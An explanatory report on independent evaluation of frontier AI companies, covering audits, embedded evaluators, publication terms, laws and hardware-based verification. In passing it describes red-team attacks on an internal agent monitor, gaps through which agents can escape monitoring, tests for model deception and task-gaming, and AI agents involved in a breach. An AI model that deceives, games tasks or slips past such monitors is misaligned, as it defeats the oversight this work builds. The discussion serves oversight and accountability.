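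These evaluators vary in independence. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation by a developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by independent researchers. Companies tend to call anyone from another organization a third party, but an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model is partly a second party, even if the developer doesn't pay them.

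### What an audit would check

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' safety claims and supplement their expertise "in appropriate contexts". Brundage and colleagues wanted stricter audits, which would verify a company's safety and security claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Judging practices matters because a company can be truthful about poor safeguards.

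The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, since a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's did in July. Auditors would interview staff and would need access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions.

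Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. They recommend this level as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI. At the second level, the auditor sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The two higher levels are not yet feasible.

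They also want each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change. A company can change its models and software within days, so a certificate that was accurate in August may mislead customers in September.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators stay at AI companies rather than visit once a year, as an auditor may. They would usually work on the developer's premises, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Government inspectors already work this way in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. Anthropic also makes the comparison with bank examiners but admits that it is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

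METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, ran the first pilot in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic. In the same period, METR tested the most capable internal models of four developers and examined their raw reasoning text for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covered more companies, but the three weeks at Anthropic better tested whether a company's safeguards work inside the company.

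Charnock and colleagues set out seven design questions and a recommended starting point for each.

| Design question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security limits on those agents, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Through the same systems, people and documents as comparable employees, plus anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse |
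| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | Throughout, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern the work? | Terms on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and eventually a government body |

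They chose the first three targets because these matter most when a company uses its own AI agents internally and are hard to judge from outside. To assess monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitor covers the agents' important actions, whether it flags harmful ones, and whether anyone responds properly to the flags. OpenAI failed to respond properly to flags before the Hugging Face breach.

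Evaluators would test security limits by trying to get agents past the restrictions. To assess alignment, they would test whether a model deceives people or games its tasks at any stage of its development, and whether current training methods are likely to keep working on stronger models. Employee-like access may help here because models increasingly recognize tests, and it would let evaluators read records of ordinary work as well as test results.

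Embedded evaluators also take up company staff time, may uncover legal problems, and could carry secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision, limits on what evaluators take off the premises, and a waiting period before they work for a rival.

### One claim, checked four ways

Suppose a company announces, "Our monitoring covers all internal agents."

A press statement shows only that the company made the claim, though critics can quote it later if it proves false. The company may also believe the claim and be wrong. Anthropic did not know for about eleven months that its biology classifiers were off on the platforms its contractors used.

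In an outside test, the company lets an evaluator send the monitor examples of agents misbehaving. If the monitor catches 95 out of 100, the evaluator learns something about its quality. But the evaluator cannot tell from the test whether the company has connected the monitor to every agent, which was the claim in the statement.

An auditor could ask for a list of all agent runs and compare it with the monitor's logs. If 2% of runs bypass the monitor, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. That holds only if the list is complete, and someone who launches agents by an unusual route may bypass both the monitor and the list. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the classifiers' logs were also off, so an auditor who sampled only those logs would not have found the gap.

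An embedded evaluator can look for agents that are missing from the company's list of monitored agents. If the company's computing records show that agents used 100,000 chip-hours in a week and the monitor's logs account for 97,000, the evaluator can ask about the other 3,000. The evaluator can also ask engineers how they start agents, start a harmless test agent in each of those ways, and see whether the monitor reacts. A month later, the evaluator can repeat the test.

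| Check | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | The company's public position | Whether the claim is true |
| Outside test | How well the monitor catches the test cases | Agents that the monitor never sees |
| Audit | Whether the agents on the company's list have monitoring | Agents missing from the list |
| Embedded assessment | Whether the list matches other records, and whether the monitor works in practice | Records the company hides, and changes after the last check |

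Even the embedded evaluator could not prove that the company monitors all agent activity. The company would do better to state what share it monitors and how it measures that share, because an evaluator could then check the number.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have offered

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential material, not to approve whole reports.

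On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters describes the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space. They have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

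Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. To judge a review by an "independent evaluator", readers therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

### What companies did with earlier findings

A good evaluation is of limited use if the company ignores it. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, an attempt to measure how often companies respond. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and kept 211 that described a possible safety hazard, under the companies' own frameworks, in an identifiable model or developer.

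Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no public response in which the company credited the evaluation and took a specific and proportionate step, such as adding a safeguard or restricting access. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so the 86% of warnings with no recorded response may include some that companies acted on. If companies had silently fixed half of those 154, the true response rate would be 57%, compared with the 14% that the public can see. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company silently fixed a flaw or ignored it, which is a good reason to require companies to answer findings in writing.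 Stephen Casper, the study's first author, also co-wrote both the auditing proposal and the embedded assessment proposal, so it would be useful for someone with less stake in the result to repeat the classification.

### Companies choose the evaluators

AI companies control the timing, scope and publication of outside reviews. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that they also largely decide who does the work, who pays and how people interpret the results. Companies and evaluators negotiate testing time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release. SecureBio got four, although a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted describes at least 20 as often necessary.

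Money and friendship can also affect evaluators' independence. Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a business relationship to protect.

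METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company employees and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. By contrast, *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' conflicts of interest and level of access.

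Anthropic and others can reply that few people understand these models well enough to test them, and that most of those who do have worked with the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant with experience in the nuclear industry, told NPR much the same. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still rely on the accounts. But in the United States those auditors answer to a regulator, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors approved false accounts at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors that could withdraw accreditation. They also propose standard contracts, to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies.

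The best evidence that an evaluator can stay independent under present conditions comes from METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that second judgment even though Anthropic could not have welcomed it. This is weak evidence, however, about evaluators that need Anthropic's approval to publish.

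### Access without published evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up another objection, that an evaluator may see everything and still give the public nothing it can check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews with Anthropic's researchers and on internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have drawn other conclusions from it.

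*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, was a lighter review under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part, but redacted nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so there was probably less to redact. Evaluators with more access seem to face more redaction, even when they have stronger rights.

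Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. That argument is reasonable, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. METR did what it could by listing which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. Readers must now trust METR's reading of the data instead of Anthropic's account of its own speed.

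Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but the public can accept this more easily because the examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change. METR can only publish its findings, so its work has much less influence when it cannot show the evidence.

### Claims too vague to audit

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, thinks the talk of auditing has come too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions. An auditor's certification of such claims would mean very little, and researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

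She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the danger, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could then learn from each other's safety work, scientists with no stake in the companies could join the debate, and readers could tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Her own investigation came close to this, though it left out the prompts used to analyze the transcripts. METR's November report fell well short because of its redactions.

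METR's doubt about Anthropic's early warning threshold supports her argument. When two groups with access to much the same private data can disagree about whether a model has crossed it, the threshold is probably too vague to audit.

Supporters of audits can reply that many useful claims are already precise enough to audit. For example, an auditor can check whether a classifier runs on every platform or whether staff stop an agent within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI says that a useful report should state which claim a test was set up to support. Auditors could start with such claims now, while researchers work on the harder question of whether a model would turn against its developers. However, the public may mistake a clean audit of the easier claims for evidence that the model would not do so.

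### What the accord and the laws require

| Measure | Force | Who checks the company |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | An auditor or evaluator the company works with |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compulsory for large developers | A third party the company retains every year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compulsory from January 2027 | A state office, mainly through the company's own documents and reports |
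| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Optional certification | A private body that the state has approved |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Compulsory enrollment for AI auditors | A state agency keeps a register of the auditors |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory, with fines since August 2026 | The European Commission or experts it appoints |

The signers of the White House accord pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reports that the accord gives no clear instructions for the outside reviews. Each company can therefore decide what its evaluator sees and who learns the result, and faces no legal penalty if the result is bad. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to the models, and protection from retaliation.

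Illinois comes closest to requiring an audit in the sense Brundage and colleagues intend. Charnock and colleagues quote the duty to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law. This duty is an exception to NPR's report that no law requires third-party evaluations, though NPR is right about tests of models. The company hires the auditor, who checks whether the company has met its legal obligations, including publishing a framework that describes how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. A company with an unambitious framework could pass. The audits' value to the public will depend on how much of each report people can read.

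New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will collect the reports and publish its own report each year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require an audit, so the state will often learn of a violation only if the company or an employee reports it.

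As introduced, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers. In return, a certified company would have had a defense against some lawsuits over injuries its AI caused, for as long as it kept its certification. The danger is that certifiers would compete for customers by setting weaker standards. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would have specified how an auditor should decide whether a model is safe.

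The European Union's powers are stronger. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU system is the only one of these checks that lets a public authority both choose the evaluator and act on the result. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn only the outcome. Its power also centers on models on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

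### Checking a model without seeing it

Some of the conflict over secrecy might ease if an evaluator could test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine ways for rival governments to check each other, and many of the same tools could apply to companies. One uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A test would run roughly like this:

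1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the score.
2. The company supplies the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator supplies the encrypted questions.
3. The chip produces a signed hash of the program it has loaded, so both sides can confirm that it is the one they agreed on.
4. Each side then releases its key, the program runs inside the sealed area, and both receive the score.

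The evaluator never gets the model, and the company never sees the questions, so the company cannot train its next model on them. If the company also publishes a hash of the model, the evaluator can later confirm that customers are using the version that passed. This would have helped with Astra, because the AI Security Institute and OpenAI's customers had different versions.

NVIDIA's AI chips already support a form of sealed testing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government, although an ordinary company would be a weaker opponent. They also stress that secure hardware cannot improve a poor test. OpenAI's traps and the British institute's simulation ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders, and sealing both tests inside a chip would not have shown which result mattered more.

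A verifier could also check a promise to limit training. The company would keep a register of everything its chips do, and the verifier would re-run a random sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, or 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and verified jobs account for 14 million. If a forbidden training run would need 5 million, the remaining 400,000 are too few to hide it. The verifier would have to know about all of the company's chips and re-run the jobs in a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

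The method suits large training runs better than a pause like OpenAI's in August. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which can look very similar to serving customers because the model spends much of its time producing answers. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could record what the chip is doing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They judged that most of the mechanisms they studied still needed years of research.

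Interviews and whistleblower programs have been recommended as interim measures. They need no new hardware and can expose many kinds of false claim. An engineer who knows how to start agents without the monitor detecting them can explain it to an evaluator in a few minutes. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, METR asked developers to let evaluators interview staff in private.
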